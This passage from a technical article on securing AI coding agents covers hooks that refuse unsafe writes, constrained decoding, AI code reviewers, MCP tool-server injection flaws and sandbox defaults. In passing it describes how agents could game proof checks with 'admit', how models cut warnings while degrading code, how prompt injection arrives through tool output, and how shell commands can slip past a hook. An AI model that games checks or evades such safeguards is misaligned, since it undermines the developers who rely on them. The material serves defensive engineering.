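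This doesn't show that a long list is harmful in itself, because the requirements also made the programs harder to write, and mistakes in database code were the leading cause of failure. A rule about strlcpy changes far less of a program. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, supplying all 218 principles worked about as well as supplying only the relevant ones. Tsuchida and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the length of the project file didn't affect how often agents followed a rule.

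Gloaguen and colleagues found that project instruction files raised the cost of a task by more than 20% on average without significantly changing the success rate, because the agents explored and tested more. They advise developers to include only what an agent needs and can't find in the project's other documentation. A ban on strcpy would qualify in a project that has its own replacement.

### Manual pages and design decisions

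OpenBSD's manual page for strlcpy is also a written instruction, but a programmer has to open it, while a harness loads the project file in every session. Both depend on the reader to apply them. SonarSource, which publishes rules for code checkers, gives programmers questions to ask themselves on its page about strcpy. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would gain little from such a page unless someone restated it for the code at hand. In PRECEPT's form, a rule for strlcpy might read:

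```
Situation:  a function copies text into a buffer that its caller supplies
Check:      take the buffer's size as a parameter and pass it to strlcpy;
            return an error if the result is at least that size
Allow:      text that exactly fills the buffer, including the terminator
```

This rule is meant to prevent an agent from copying `sizeof(path)` from code where it is correct into a function where `path` is a pointer. Nobody has tested it, and an agent could still ignore it.

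A project file can also point agents to safe functions they might overlook. Voria and colleagues note that, in an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used tools far more often when the file named them. Naming library functions might also help with ones such as OpenSC's `sc_append_file_id`, which GPT-5.6 Sol found in its search results but didn't use.

Instructions can also cover design decisions that library functions leave to the programmer. The return value of strlcpy shows that a string was too long, but the programmer still has to decide that the program should reject a long file name and may shorten a title in a log. Similarly, a database library doesn't determine who is allowed to see an invoice. A project file can state both rules in a sentence.

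The automatic methods have done worst on such decisions. SecureForge's prompts did not reduce missing authentication, where a program fails to check who is using it. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication requires design decisions beyond a single file. People who know the project therefore have to write these rules, but so far they seldom write security rules. Of the 8,726 explicit instructions Voria and colleagues found that an agent could act on, only 118 (1.4%) concerned security.

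## Checks that block unsafe code before it is saved

A hook enforces a rule that the model could ignore if it were only a line in a project file. The harness runs the hook before every write, so code must meet the rule before it is saved. Such checks are still unusual. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of 142 studies by Jha, Anand and colleagues, found that most defenses for coding agents rely on a model's judgment.

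### How a refusal works

The hook receives the agent's tool call, which contains the file name and the new text. In Claude Code, the hook blocks the write by exiting with status 2. The harness then drops the call and gives the model the hook's message instead of the usual result. The model can propose a corrected version, which the hook also checks.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a working example in which agents write mathematical proofs that software is correct. The proof language has commands such as `admit`, which accept a step without proving it, so an agent could use them to make any proof pass. Before each write or edit, one of Aria's hooks compares the file's old and new contents and blocks any change that adds such a command. If the finished proof fails, a loop restarts the agent with the verifier's error message.

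A less strict design saves the file first and reports problems afterward. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness runs a quick check after each edit to a Python file and adds any findings, such as undefined names, to the result returned to the model. This works well for problems that are normal in unfinished code, like a name the agent hasn't defined yet, but refusing to save is better for code that should never be in the project, even briefly. The harness also checks for repeated, identical failing calls, which could otherwise use up all of an agent's steps after a refusal.

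### YUL and outdated packages

The best measurements of checks that refuse unsafe code concern a different mistake, the use of vulnerable package versions. Most programs use packages, which are software that other people publish in an online registry. An agent lists the packages it needs in a file called a manifest, often with version numbers it remembers from its training data. Those versions may have vulnerabilities that later releases have fixed.

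Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, present a hook that checks each package against its registry. It refuses the write in three cases, which the following lines from a Python manifest illustrate:

| The agent's line | Problem | YUL's message |
|---|---|---|
| `numpy==1.26.4` | the latest release is 2.5.4 | use 2.5.4 |
| `pandas<3` | the range excludes the latest release, 3.0.6 | use `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` |
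| `numpyfast` | no such package exists | use a real package |

An invented package name is dangerous because an attacker can register it and publish malicious code under it. YUL also checks commands that specify a version, such as `npm install react@19.3.1`. It allows `npm install react` because that command fetches the latest release.

Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any package. They ran every task three times with YUL and three times without it, using Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in another harness, OpenCode. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never declared the package the task was about.

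| Runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Without YUL, outdated version | 42 of 146 (28.8%) | 54 of 139 (38.8%) |
| With YUL, outdated at first | 42 of 144 (29.2%) | 54 of 148 (36.5%) |
| With YUL, never corrected | 3 of 144 (2.1%) | 2 of 148 (1.4%) |

With YUL installed, the agents' first attempts were outdated about as often as before, but the hook led them to correct 93% and 96% of their outdated choices. The experiment had no group of agents with only a written instruction to use the latest release, so it doesn't show how much the hook adds to such an instruction.

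The five uncorrected runs had three causes. In two Opus runs, the agent declared an old version in a platform-specific section of a Rust manifest. YUL didn't read that section, so it let the version through. In another run, Opus deliberately kept an older release for compatibility.

The other two were DeepSeek runs in which the model didn't accept YUL's message. The hook proposed releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in one run the model reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to steer an agent). DeepSeek raised this suspicion in 11 runs but usually accepted the new version, in one case after checking it against GitHub's official list.

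Such doubts never appeared in Opus's output. Claude Code's built-in instructions identify hook feedback as coming from the user, while OpenCode returned YUL's message as an error from the writing tool, without indicating who wrote it. The two setups also used different models, so the experiment can't separate the harness's effect from the model's. Still, an agent should be wary of unexplained orders in a tool's output, and a harness can help by labeling a hook's message as the user's rule.

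### When the usual command is already safe

The runs without YUL also allow a comparison between package systems. The table combines both models.

| Package system | How agents usually added a package | Outdated versions |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | `npm install` | 0 of 17 runs |
| PyPI (Python) | `uv add` | 0 of 44 |
| Cargo (Rust) | `cargo add` | 5 of 51 |
| Go | `go get` | 6 of 53 |
| Maven (Java) | typing the version, often after looking it up | 25 of 60 |
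| GitHub Actions | typing the version from memory | 60 of 60 |

In the first four systems, the usual command looks up the latest release and enters it in the manifest. Agents declared an outdated version in only 11 of those 165 runs (6.7%). GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running builds and tests, has no such command. Agents wrote `actions/checkout@v4`, for example, when the latest release was v7.0.1.

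The package systems differ in other ways, such as how often new versions appear. But the same pattern shows up within Cargo, where the outdated versions came from runs where the agent typed a version number instead of using `cargo add`. A command like this is secure by default, like a good library function, because the obvious step gives the right result even if the caller doesn't know the current version. The models had learned these commands in training, and no hook had to enforce them.

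Excluding GitHub Actions sharply lowers the share of runs with an outdated version, to 12 of 116 (10.3%) for Opus and 24 of 109 (22.0%) for DeepSeek. A GitHub Actions label such as v4 normally points to the newest release in the version 4 series, so a workflow that uses it can still receive fixes. Sharma and colleagues counted outdated versions whether or not they were vulnerable.

### Is the latest version the safest?

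Sometimes an older release is the right choice. One task required a program that runs on Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old version of the Kotlin language because newer versions no longer support Java 7. Always requiring the latest release would either break such a program or push the agent to try to bypass the hook.

The latest release can also be dangerous, because an attacker who takes over a package can publish malicious code as a new version, which YUL would then require. Some projects therefore use a cooldown: their update tools wait several days before adopting a new release, so that others have time to discover an attack. Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns prolong exposure to publicly known flaws. They cite research in which systems with outdated packages were four times as likely to have security issues, though neglected systems may have more problems for other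 reasons.

A hook can enforce a different rule just as easily. An earlier hook by Bagmar and Saraf, which Sharma and colleagues describe, accepts old versions unless they have known vulnerabilities. It checks only installation commands and stopped 10 of 11 simulated attacks. A project could also require the newest release that has been public for at least a week, with an exception for urgent fixes and a marked opt-out for compatibility. Choosing the rule takes some care, because the hook will reliably enforce even a bad one.

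### A hook that rejects strcpy

The following Python script illustrates how a Claude Code hook could refuse new calls to strcpy. Nobody has measured how agents respond to it.

```python
import json, os, re, sys

def count(text):
    return len(re.findall(r"\bstrcpy\s*\(", text))

call = json.load(sys.stdin)["tool_input"]
path = call["file_path"]
if "content" in call:                        # the agent writes a whole file
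    new = call["content"]
    old = open(path).read() if os.path.exists(path) else ""
else:                                        # the agent replaces one passage
    new, old = call["new_string"], call["old_string"]

if path.endswith((".c", ".h")) and count(new) > count(old):
    print("This project does not allow new calls to strcpy. Use strlcpy, pass\n"
          "the full size of the destination buffer, and return an error if the\n"
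          "result is greater than or equal to that size.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The script counts the calls to strcpy before and after the change and refuses if the number rises. An agent can therefore still edit an old file that is full of them. If the agent proposes `strcpy(path, homedir);`, the harness returns the message, and a good second attempt would be:

```
if (strlcpy(path, homedir, sizeof(path)) >= sizeof(path))
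        return (ENAMETOOLONG);
```

The check only searches text, so it also refuses a comment that contains "strcpy(". More importantly, it accepts all of these lines:

| Code that passes the hook | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| `strlcpy(path, homedir, strlen(homedir) + 1);` | the size comes from the source, so the copy can overflow |
| `strlcpy(path, homedir, sizeof(path));` | the program ignores the result and may use a shortened path |
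| `while ((*dst++ = *src++) != '\0');` | a hand-written loop copies without any limit |
| `memcpy(path, homedir, strlen(homedir) + 1);` | the copy ignores the size of the buffer |
| `sprintf(path, "%s", homedir);` | another function writes without a limit |

A project can close some of these gaps by adding sprintf and strcat to the list, and the compiler can catch some wrong sizes. gcc and clang can also warn when a caller ignores the return value of a function marked with the warn_unused_result attribute. But a project can't ban memcpy or loops, which have too many legitimate uses. An agent can also create a file with a shell command, which bypasses this hook. Running the same check before a change is merged would cover files created that way.

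YUL's high correction rates may not carry over to strcpy. YUL's message contains the exact version number the agent should use, but the strcpy message can't contain the buffer's size, because that depends on the program. If path is a pointer, the agent has to add a size parameter and change every caller. It also has to decide how to handle truncation. A hurried agent could pass the hook with any of the lines in the table.

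Experiments with similar feedback show that this risk is real. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies and retested many of the techniques they propose for improving generated code. When models revised their code to reduce the problems reported by a static checker, warnings fell, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. On one widely used set of programming tasks, the share of correct solutions fell by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single attempt, although there was no clear loss on programming contests held after the models' training. Techniques aimed at security reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. A hook with a single rule gives a model fewer opportunities to game the check than a long list of warnings does, but a team that tries one should test the resulting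 programs as well as count the remaining calls to strcpy.

### Blocking code while the model writes it

A hook sees code only after the model has written it. Constrained decoding intervenes earlier, while the model chooses each token, a word or part of a word. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, a separate program checks every possible next token against a set of rules. It gives each permitted token a 1 and each forbidden token a 0, and this list, called a mask, changes the model's probabilities:

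```
new probability = mask × old probability / total probability of permitted tokens
```

A forbidden token then cannot appear. *TreeCoder* (2025) found that models often failed to follow such restrictions when they were stated in the prompt, and that enforcing them during decoding worked better.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method against invented package names. The program restricts only the text of installation commands. When the model starts a package name, the program permits only tokens that can still lead to a name on an official list, and it lets the name end only when it is complete. For Python, that list has more than 700,000 entries. The method reduced the rate of invented names to zero in all five models tested and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds to each response. Giving a model real package names in its prompt had reduced one rate of invented names only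 from 16.1% to 12.2%.

The result is zero by design, since the model can't produce a name that isn't on the list. But the list also includes any package an attacker has registered, so the method doesn't protect against a malicious package with a real name.

A mask can also distort what the model writes. In an example from *AdapTrack* (2025), the rules forbid `matrix_rank`, the function the model would have chosen. The unsuitable function `matrix_power` then becomes the most likely choice, and its probability rises from 0.20% to 57.70%. This can happen because the mask works on one token at a time. The model starts with `matrix_` because `matrix_rank` is likely, and when the mask then blocks `rank`, only functions that begin with `matrix_` remain. Similarly, a model that has already written `str` when a mask blocks strcpy might continue with strncpy. A hook's message instead lets the model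 start the line again and specifies what to use.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, measured the effect on security with 91 short tasks in C, C++ and Python. Their rules blocked some phrases and required others, such as snprintf in place of sprintf, or this test before an array access:

```
if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})
```

The decoder fills in the names of the index and the size. It keeps several partial programs at once and adds the required phrases to some of them, so that it doesn't commit to a place for a phrase too early. The table shows the percentage of programs that worked, and the percentage that worked and had no flaws that two static checkers could find. The first figure in each pair is for the same search method without rules.

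| Model | Working and secure | Working |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 33.8 → 51.3 | 61.4 → 61.1 |
| StarCoder2 | 46.1 → 59.6 | 77.6 → 70.8 |
| CodeGemma | 50.5 → 59.3 | 78.4 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3 | 49.9 → 58.5 | 82.2 → 72.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 46.6 → 58.0 | 80.7 → 71.9 |
| Code Llama | 49.0 → 60.9 | 81.7 → 69.8 |

The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 9 to 17 points in every model, but the share that worked at all fell by as much as 12 points. These models are small and old, and a stronger one might lose fewer working programs. Fu and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for each task, knowing which weakness the task was likely to trigger. An agent's ordinary tasks don't come with that information. The decoder didn't always satisfy the rules, so the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per task to collect ten programs that did.

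Other methods use a second model, trained on security, to make safer tokens more likely without forbidding any. *CoGate* (2026) found that earlier versions of this approach failed on types of vulnerability absent from the second model's training data, and proposes using that model's adjustments only when its confidence is high. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports that one such method makes generation two to three times slower.

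### The case for hard constraints

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), Benjamin Livshits of Imperial College London argues that probabilistic methods can't make generated code secure. He criticizes having one AI system check or attack code written by another, which he calls "fighting fire with fire". The most important flaws are often on paths that a program rarely takes, such as the handling of an unusual error. A large program has too many paths for any checker to explore them all, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. An attacker can focus on a single target, spend longer on it, or return a year later with a stronger model.

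Mathematical proof would give a firmer guarantee, but someone has to confirm that the formal specification matches what the program should do. Livshits doubts that developers who accept every change an agent proposes will check this carefully. He would instead enforce rules during generation, so that the model can't write code that accesses an array without a bounds check or puts unsanitized text on a web page.

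The main difficulty, according to Livshits, is that a model that writes from left to right has only a partial program at every step, so the decoder can't tell whether a missing check will make the code unsafe or will be added later. He hopes diffusion models will help, because they draft a whole piece of code and then refine it, so a rule could apply to a complete function. He expects such local rules to achieve a lot because most security fixes change only a line or two within one function.

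Livshits reports no experiment, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Fu and colleagues tested a method that also revises all the tokens of a program together, though not with a diffusion model. With StarCoder2, 46.1% of the programs worked, compared with 77.6% for ordinary decoding, and 39.6% were both working and secure, compared with 46.1%. The method had trouble even telling "[" from "(". The test used one small model in 2024, so it doesn't rule out the idea.

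A short fix can also depend on code elsewhere in the program. In one vulnerability in Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, developers changed the kind of index that a function expected, but a caller elsewhere still passed the old kind. A rule that checked either function alone would have missed the error.

Livshits's examples resemble existing defaults. Rust inserts bounds checks whether a person or a model writes the code, and clang's -fbounds-safety extension does the same for C. A project that can use such a compiler gains little from enforcing the same checks in the decoder. Masking tokens, like steering a model's activations, also requires access that online services usually don't give, while a hook needs only a harness that supports it. His warning about rare paths is more convincing, but it applies much less to a check that refuses a recognizable call wherever it appears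 than to one that has to search for a flaw.

### AI reviewers that read every line

Hooks and decoding rules catch only mistakes that someone has described in advance. A reviewer can find others, and AI reviewers can read as much code as agents write. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI reviewers should replace mandatory human review. He says people tend to approve an agent's code because it looks right and passes its tests, and can't keep up with the volume. An AI reviewer can read the whole project, run the tests and fix the problems it finds. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible. Monperrus also co-wrote YUL, so he evidently sees a use for fixed checks as well.

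OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that a model reviews every internal pull request. The reviewer found more flaws and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. That suggests the comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many flaws the reviewer misses. Trębacz also warned that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much.

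*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities. The study used 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each reviewer received the change and the project's code but no hint about the flaw, and got credit only if it explained the cause.

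The best reviewer, Grok 4.6, found 207 of the flaws (78.1%), and GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well. The weakest, MiniMax M3, found 86 (32.5%). Reviewers are improving quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 took about a minute and a half and cost an estimated 44 cents.

However, adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. Monperrus concedes that a model reviewing code may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing it, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. In Yang and colleagues' test, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent, and the four weaker models together found only one flaw that the top four had missed.

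In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem, so a developer who followed the advice might have fixed the wrong thing. Every change contained a flaw, as in the test of agents' reviews of their own code. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often reviewers raise false alarms, a rate that matters for a team that reads hundreds of reviews a day.

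On average, the AI reviewers found 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, the kind that Rust or a bounds check can prevent, but only 51.5% of logic errors, such as the invoice query without an owner check. AI reviewers therefore catch only some of the flaws that safe defaults don't prevent.

Results on Airbnb's private code were worse. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three slightly older models on 40 pull requests that had introduced flaws. The models found between 17.5% and 57.5% of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest rate, finished 12 of its 40 reviews without opening any files. The models' instructions to leave out theoretical problems rather than risk false alarms may partly explain these results.

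In a second test, the models searched existing code for known flaws. One flaw was an unsafe call to a library that reads YAML, a common format for settings files. The call can let an attacker run code on the server. In three cases, GPT-5.5 opened the file that contained the call and reported nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably found the same kind of flaw. A hook that looks for the unsafe call would block it every time, using almost no computing time. When a reviewer finds a flaw this easy to recognize, the project can add it to the hook's list, so catching the next one doesn't depend on which model does the review.

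## Safe defaults in the tools that agents run

An agent can do harm before anyone merges its code, because it runs commands, opens files and calls other programs while it works. It does this through tools, whose interfaces can be safe or unsafe by default, just like those of library functions. Many tools paste text from the model into a shell command. Like strcpy, such a tool is safe only if every caller makes sure the input is harmless.

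### A file name with a semicolon

Suppose a tool counts the lines in a file. The model supplies the file's name, and the tool runs the standard Unix program wc. In Python, the tool's author can start wc in two ways:

```python
subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)     # one string for the shell
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])              # a list of separate arguments
```

With `notes.txt`, the two lines do the same thing. But `report;date` is also a legal file name on Unix. The first line turns it into the text `wc -l report;date` and passes that to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In the shell, a semicolon separates one command from the next. The second line starts `wc` directly, without a shell.

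```
                  program    argument 1    argument 2
shell string      wc         -l            report
                  date
argument list     wc         -l            report;date
```

With the shell string, the computer counts the lines of the wrong file and then runs `date`, which harmlessly prints the time. But the shell would run any other command in its place with all the user's permissions.

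The shell string is safe only if the name contains no character with a special meaning to the shell. A space is one such character, so the tool fails on `annual report.txt` even without an attacker. Python's function shlex.quote wraps a name so that the shell treats it as a single word, but the tool's author has to remember to use it in every call, much as users of strncpy had to remember the final zero. The argument list has no such precondition because it keeps the name separate from the command, as the safe invoice query kept the user's text separate from the SQL.

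The list doesn't control what the program does with its arguments. Most Unix programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so if a file is called `-c`, wc changes what it counts and never opens the file. By convention, two hyphens mark the end of the options, so `["wc", "-l", "--", name]` handles this name correctly. The tool's developer still has to know that convention and whether the program follows it.

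### Flaws in tool servers

Users can give an agent more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The harness shows the model each tool's name, description and argument types. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks the tool and fills in the arguments. An argument's type is often just "string", which, like the declaration of strcpy, cannot express the condition that makes a value safe. An attacker can also supply the value through a prompt injection in a web page or bug report that the agent reads.

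Two studies classified the vulnerabilities made public by February 2026. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 in servers, clients and libraries. Seven were command injections, the fault in the first line of Python above, and five were path traversals, in which a tool reaches files outside its permitted directory. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covered only servers but also drew on project issue lists. It found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, including 27 command injections and nine path traversals. The two collections overlap, so their counts can't be added, but these old, well-understood mistakes are common in both.

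Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git had three of the critical flaws collected by He and colleagues. Two of its tools passed values from the model to Git unchecked. The study's example value begins with `--output`, which Git reads as an option, so passing it in an argument list would not have been enough to make it safe. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025 by checking the arguments.

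Collections of published flaws don't show how common such flaws are. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 public repositories, tracing values from each tool's arguments to functions that run commands, open files or fetch web addresses. An agent then called the suspicious tools to check that the flaws were real, and this process found 106 new vulnerabilities. That is fewer than three per 1,000 repositories, but the scan counted only three types of flaw, and only those that an agent could trigger from start to finish.

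Searches of source code alone give higher numbers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 377 servers with suspected vulnerabilities in a single registry. Manual checks of 41 of them confirmed 37. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports about 1,410 servers with calls that run operating-system commands. The choice between a string and a list matters in each of those calls, though the calls aren't necessarily flawed.

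Servers that anyone can reach over the internet are less secure. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 of them in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities. Nearly 92% of these servers didn't use OAuth, the protocol's optional login standard. Across a wider group of 640 servers, 687 tools offered shell command execution without access control. Passing arguments as a list can't protect such a tool, because its purpose is to run whatever command it receives.

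### Who should check the arguments

Sun, Kang and colleagues found that models sometimes replace suspicious arguments with harmless ones before calling a tool. Shi and colleagues designed SpellSmith to encourage this. It adds a warning to each risky tool's description and has the model reconsider its calls. In tests with GPT-4o on 792 malicious prompts, it reduced the share of successful attempts from 56.6% to 0.04%.

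The effect is large, but part of it probably comes from making the model more cautious in general. Before the reconsideration step, a warning about the wrong type of flaw reduced successful attempts to 9.9%, compared with 6.7% for a warning about the right type. All the prompts were malicious, so the experiment doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the model would refuse. The flaw also stays in the server, where a different model or an ordinary program can still trigger it.

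Repairing a server is harder than writing it safely in the first place. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repairs, which changed an average of about 204 lines across three files. Nineteen switched to a secure implementation, 17 cleaned up the input, and the rest removed or isolated the feature. Four of the 41 vulnerabilities were still exploitable after the repair. Sun, Kang and colleagues consider passing arguments as a list the strongest repair for command injection because it removes the place where an injection could happen. A list of permitted values works only if it is complete, and a path check has to come after every step that changes the path.

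### What MCP makes the default

The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires servers to validate all tool inputs. This is right, but it leaves the work to each server's developer, just as C leaves each caller of strcpy to make sure the destination is large enough.

The official Python library takes over part of that work for resources, which are documents or other data that a server offers at an address. This example from Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety*, slightly shortened, offers the manuals in one directory:

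```python
DOCS_ROOT = Path("./manuals")

@mcp.resource("manuals://{+path}")
def read_manual(path: str) -> str:
    return safe_join(DOCS_ROOT, path).read_text()
```

The library checks the value of `path` before the function runs:

| Value | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `printing/setup.md` | accepted | stays below the starting directory |
| `../etc/passwd` | rejected | `..` leads out of the starting directory |
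| `/etc/passwd` | rejected | starts from the top of the file system |
| `v1.0..v2.0` | accepted | the two dots are only part of a name |
| any value with a zero byte | rejected | the operating system may treat the zero as the end of the name |

The last rule exists because C treats a zero byte (NUL) as the end of a string. Python strings can contain zero bytes, so a program could approve a full file name in Python, then pass it to a C function that reads only the part before the zero byte and opens a different file.

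These checks require no effort from the server's author, but they can't account for which directory the author intends to allow. The function safe_join checks the path against that directory. It resolves the path, including any symbolic links (files that point to other locations), and raises an error if the result is outside `DOCS_ROOT`. The documentation treats the automatic checks as a first filter and safe_join as the actual boundary, but safe_join, like strlcpy, works only if the author calls it.

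A server that needs to accept an absolute path can explicitly exempt a single parameter by name. Another setting turns off the check for `..` across the whole server. The larger gap is that the automatic checks cover resources but not tool arguments, which usually carry an agent's file names and commands. Developers who use the library's low-level interface must also call the checks themselves.

The library's own defaults have been wrong before. GitLab's advisory database lists a flaw in versions before 1.23.0 as an insecure default, with a severity of 8.1 out of 10. He and colleagues describe a similar flaw in the TypeScript library, which lacked protection against DNS rebinding, a technique that lets a malicious web page reach a server on the visitor's own computer. Changing the default in a library protects every server that updates to the new version. Developers can get such fixes without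 rewriting their servers for version 2 of the Python library, because version 1 still receives security patches, according to Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide*.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids programs that connect to servers from using a shell to open a web address, which removes a class of bugs. It also recommends, but does not require, that these programs run local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment, with minimal privileges by default.

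### Narrow tools

A tool that accepts any shell command relies on the model to avoid unsafe ones. A narrow tool performs one operation, and the model supplies only the arguments for that operation. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a research prototype from August 2026 that consists almost entirely of narrow tools. Valente wrote it in 1,471 lines of Python to show how coding agents work.

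Ark's model can choose among five actions:

| Action | What the model supplies |
|---|---|
| list files | a directory |
| read a file | a path |
| find text | the text and a directory |
| run the tests | nothing |
| finish | a patch, a text that lists the proposed changes |

Ark's action for running tests always starts pytest. No text from the model becomes part of the command, so a semicolon in that text can't start a second command. The file tools refuse paths outside the workspace, which is a temporary copy of the project. Ark checks that the final patch is well formed and shows it to the user. It applies the patch only after the user agrees, and only to the copy, so the original project doesn't change.

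Ark, using the small model GPT-5.4 mini, solved eight of ten maintenance tasks in a small online shop program for less than 50 cents in total. It needed about seven tool calls per task. In one failure, the agent raised the wrong type of error for an invalid order. In the other, it renamed a function but missed some of its uses. Neither failure was clearly due to the narrow tools, but Valente ran each task only once and had designed the tasks for this kind of agent.

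Ark can't install a package, compile a C program, start a web server to look at a page, search a project's history or run a debugger. OpenAI's Codex has more than 20 tools and the open-source harness OpenCode has at least 18, including ways to run general commands. A team could add a narrow tool for each missing job, such as one that builds the project and one that installs a package from an approved list. But that takes effort, and an agent working on an unfamiliar project will eventually need a command nobody foresaw. Narrow tools therefore suit repeated jobs, such as updating packages or fixing test failures, better than open-ended development.

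The fixed command also determines only which program starts. The project's tests are ordinary code, and pytest runs them with the user's permissions, so the operating system has to enforce any limits on what the tests can do.

### pledge and unveil

OpenBSD has two system calls for this purpose. With pledge, which first shipped in 2016, a program tells the operating system which groups of system calls it will still need. With unveil, added in 2018, it names the files and directories it will still use. A program that only reads the settings file from the earlier examples could start like this, leaving out the error checks:

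```c
unveil("/home/al/.foorc", "r");     /* this file, for reading only */
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);        /* basic operations and reading files */
```

After these lines, trying to open any other file fails as if the file didn't exist. The operating system kills the program if it tries to open a network connection or start another program. A program can give up more rights later, but it can't get any back.

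The calls don't fix the program's bugs. If the program copies a line of the file with strcpy, an overlong line still overflows the buffer, and an attacker may still take over the process. But the attacker's code has only the rights the program kept, so it can't start a shell or send data over the network.

To use pledge, a programmer has to know what the program needs, and a program that never calls pledge keeps all its rights. OpenBSD's developers could add the calls because they controlled the code, as they had when they replaced strcpy. But a coding agent runs compilers, test suites and scripts from many authors, most of whom have never heard of pledge. The harness therefore has to set the limits from outside before a command starts, without knowing exactly what the command will need.

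### The default limits of current agents

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the two best-known harnesses, can both do this, but their defaults differ. The table is based on each company's documentation.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | on | off until the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | usually the current workspace | with the sandbox on: the working directory, a temporary directory and any the user adds |
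| Network | off | with the sandbox on: each new domain needs approval |

By the definition used so far, Codex's sandbox is secure by default and Claude Code's is not, because users have to turn it on. Claude Code instead uses permission rules that make it ask the user before many actions. It has no sandbox on native Windows, where users need a Linux environment to get one. On other systems, if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it, much as OpenBSD's code kept compiling after the buffer-size check was gone. Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit instead, which is safer for a company that relies on the sandbox.

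When the sandbox is on, it also applies to any program that a command starts. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, sandboxed commands can by default read the whole computer except certain blocked directories. Anthropic warns that file limits and network limits are only effective together. Otherwise, a command could read a private key and send it elsewhere, or reach the network and alter system files.

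Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The flawed servers that He and Shi and their colleagues studied would therefore run outside the sandbox, although MCP's guidance recommends sandboxing local servers. Anthropic suggests covering everything by running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. This is safer than sandboxing only commands, but it takes more work to set up, so fewer people are likely to do it.

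### Removing a bug and limiting its damage

Argument lists and sandboxes are both called safe defaults, but they solve different problems. The file name `report;date` shows how:

| The tool uses | Result |
|---|---|
| a shell string | `date` runs with the user's full permissions |
| a shell string in a sandbox | `date` runs, but only with the files and network the sandbox allows |
| an argument list | `wc` looks for a file called `report;date` |

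The argument list prevents this bug, while the sandbox only limits the damage. The damage can still be serious, because the sandbox must let the agent write to the project, so a faulty command can delete everything there. Ark's temporary copy protects against that loss.

A sandbox can limit the damage from a bug that nobody knew about in advance. It also limits mistakes that aren't bugs in any tool, such as an agent deleting the wrong directory. A hook that looks for "rm -rf" only matches the command's text, so it can miss the same deletion written another way, while in a sandbox the operating system checks the action itself. If a tool's purpose is to run arbitrary commands, there is no bug class to remove, and the remaining option is to limit what those commands can do. A project should use argument lists for tools with a fixed job and run everything in a sandbox, since each covers cases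 that the other misses.

### Approvals and switching limits off

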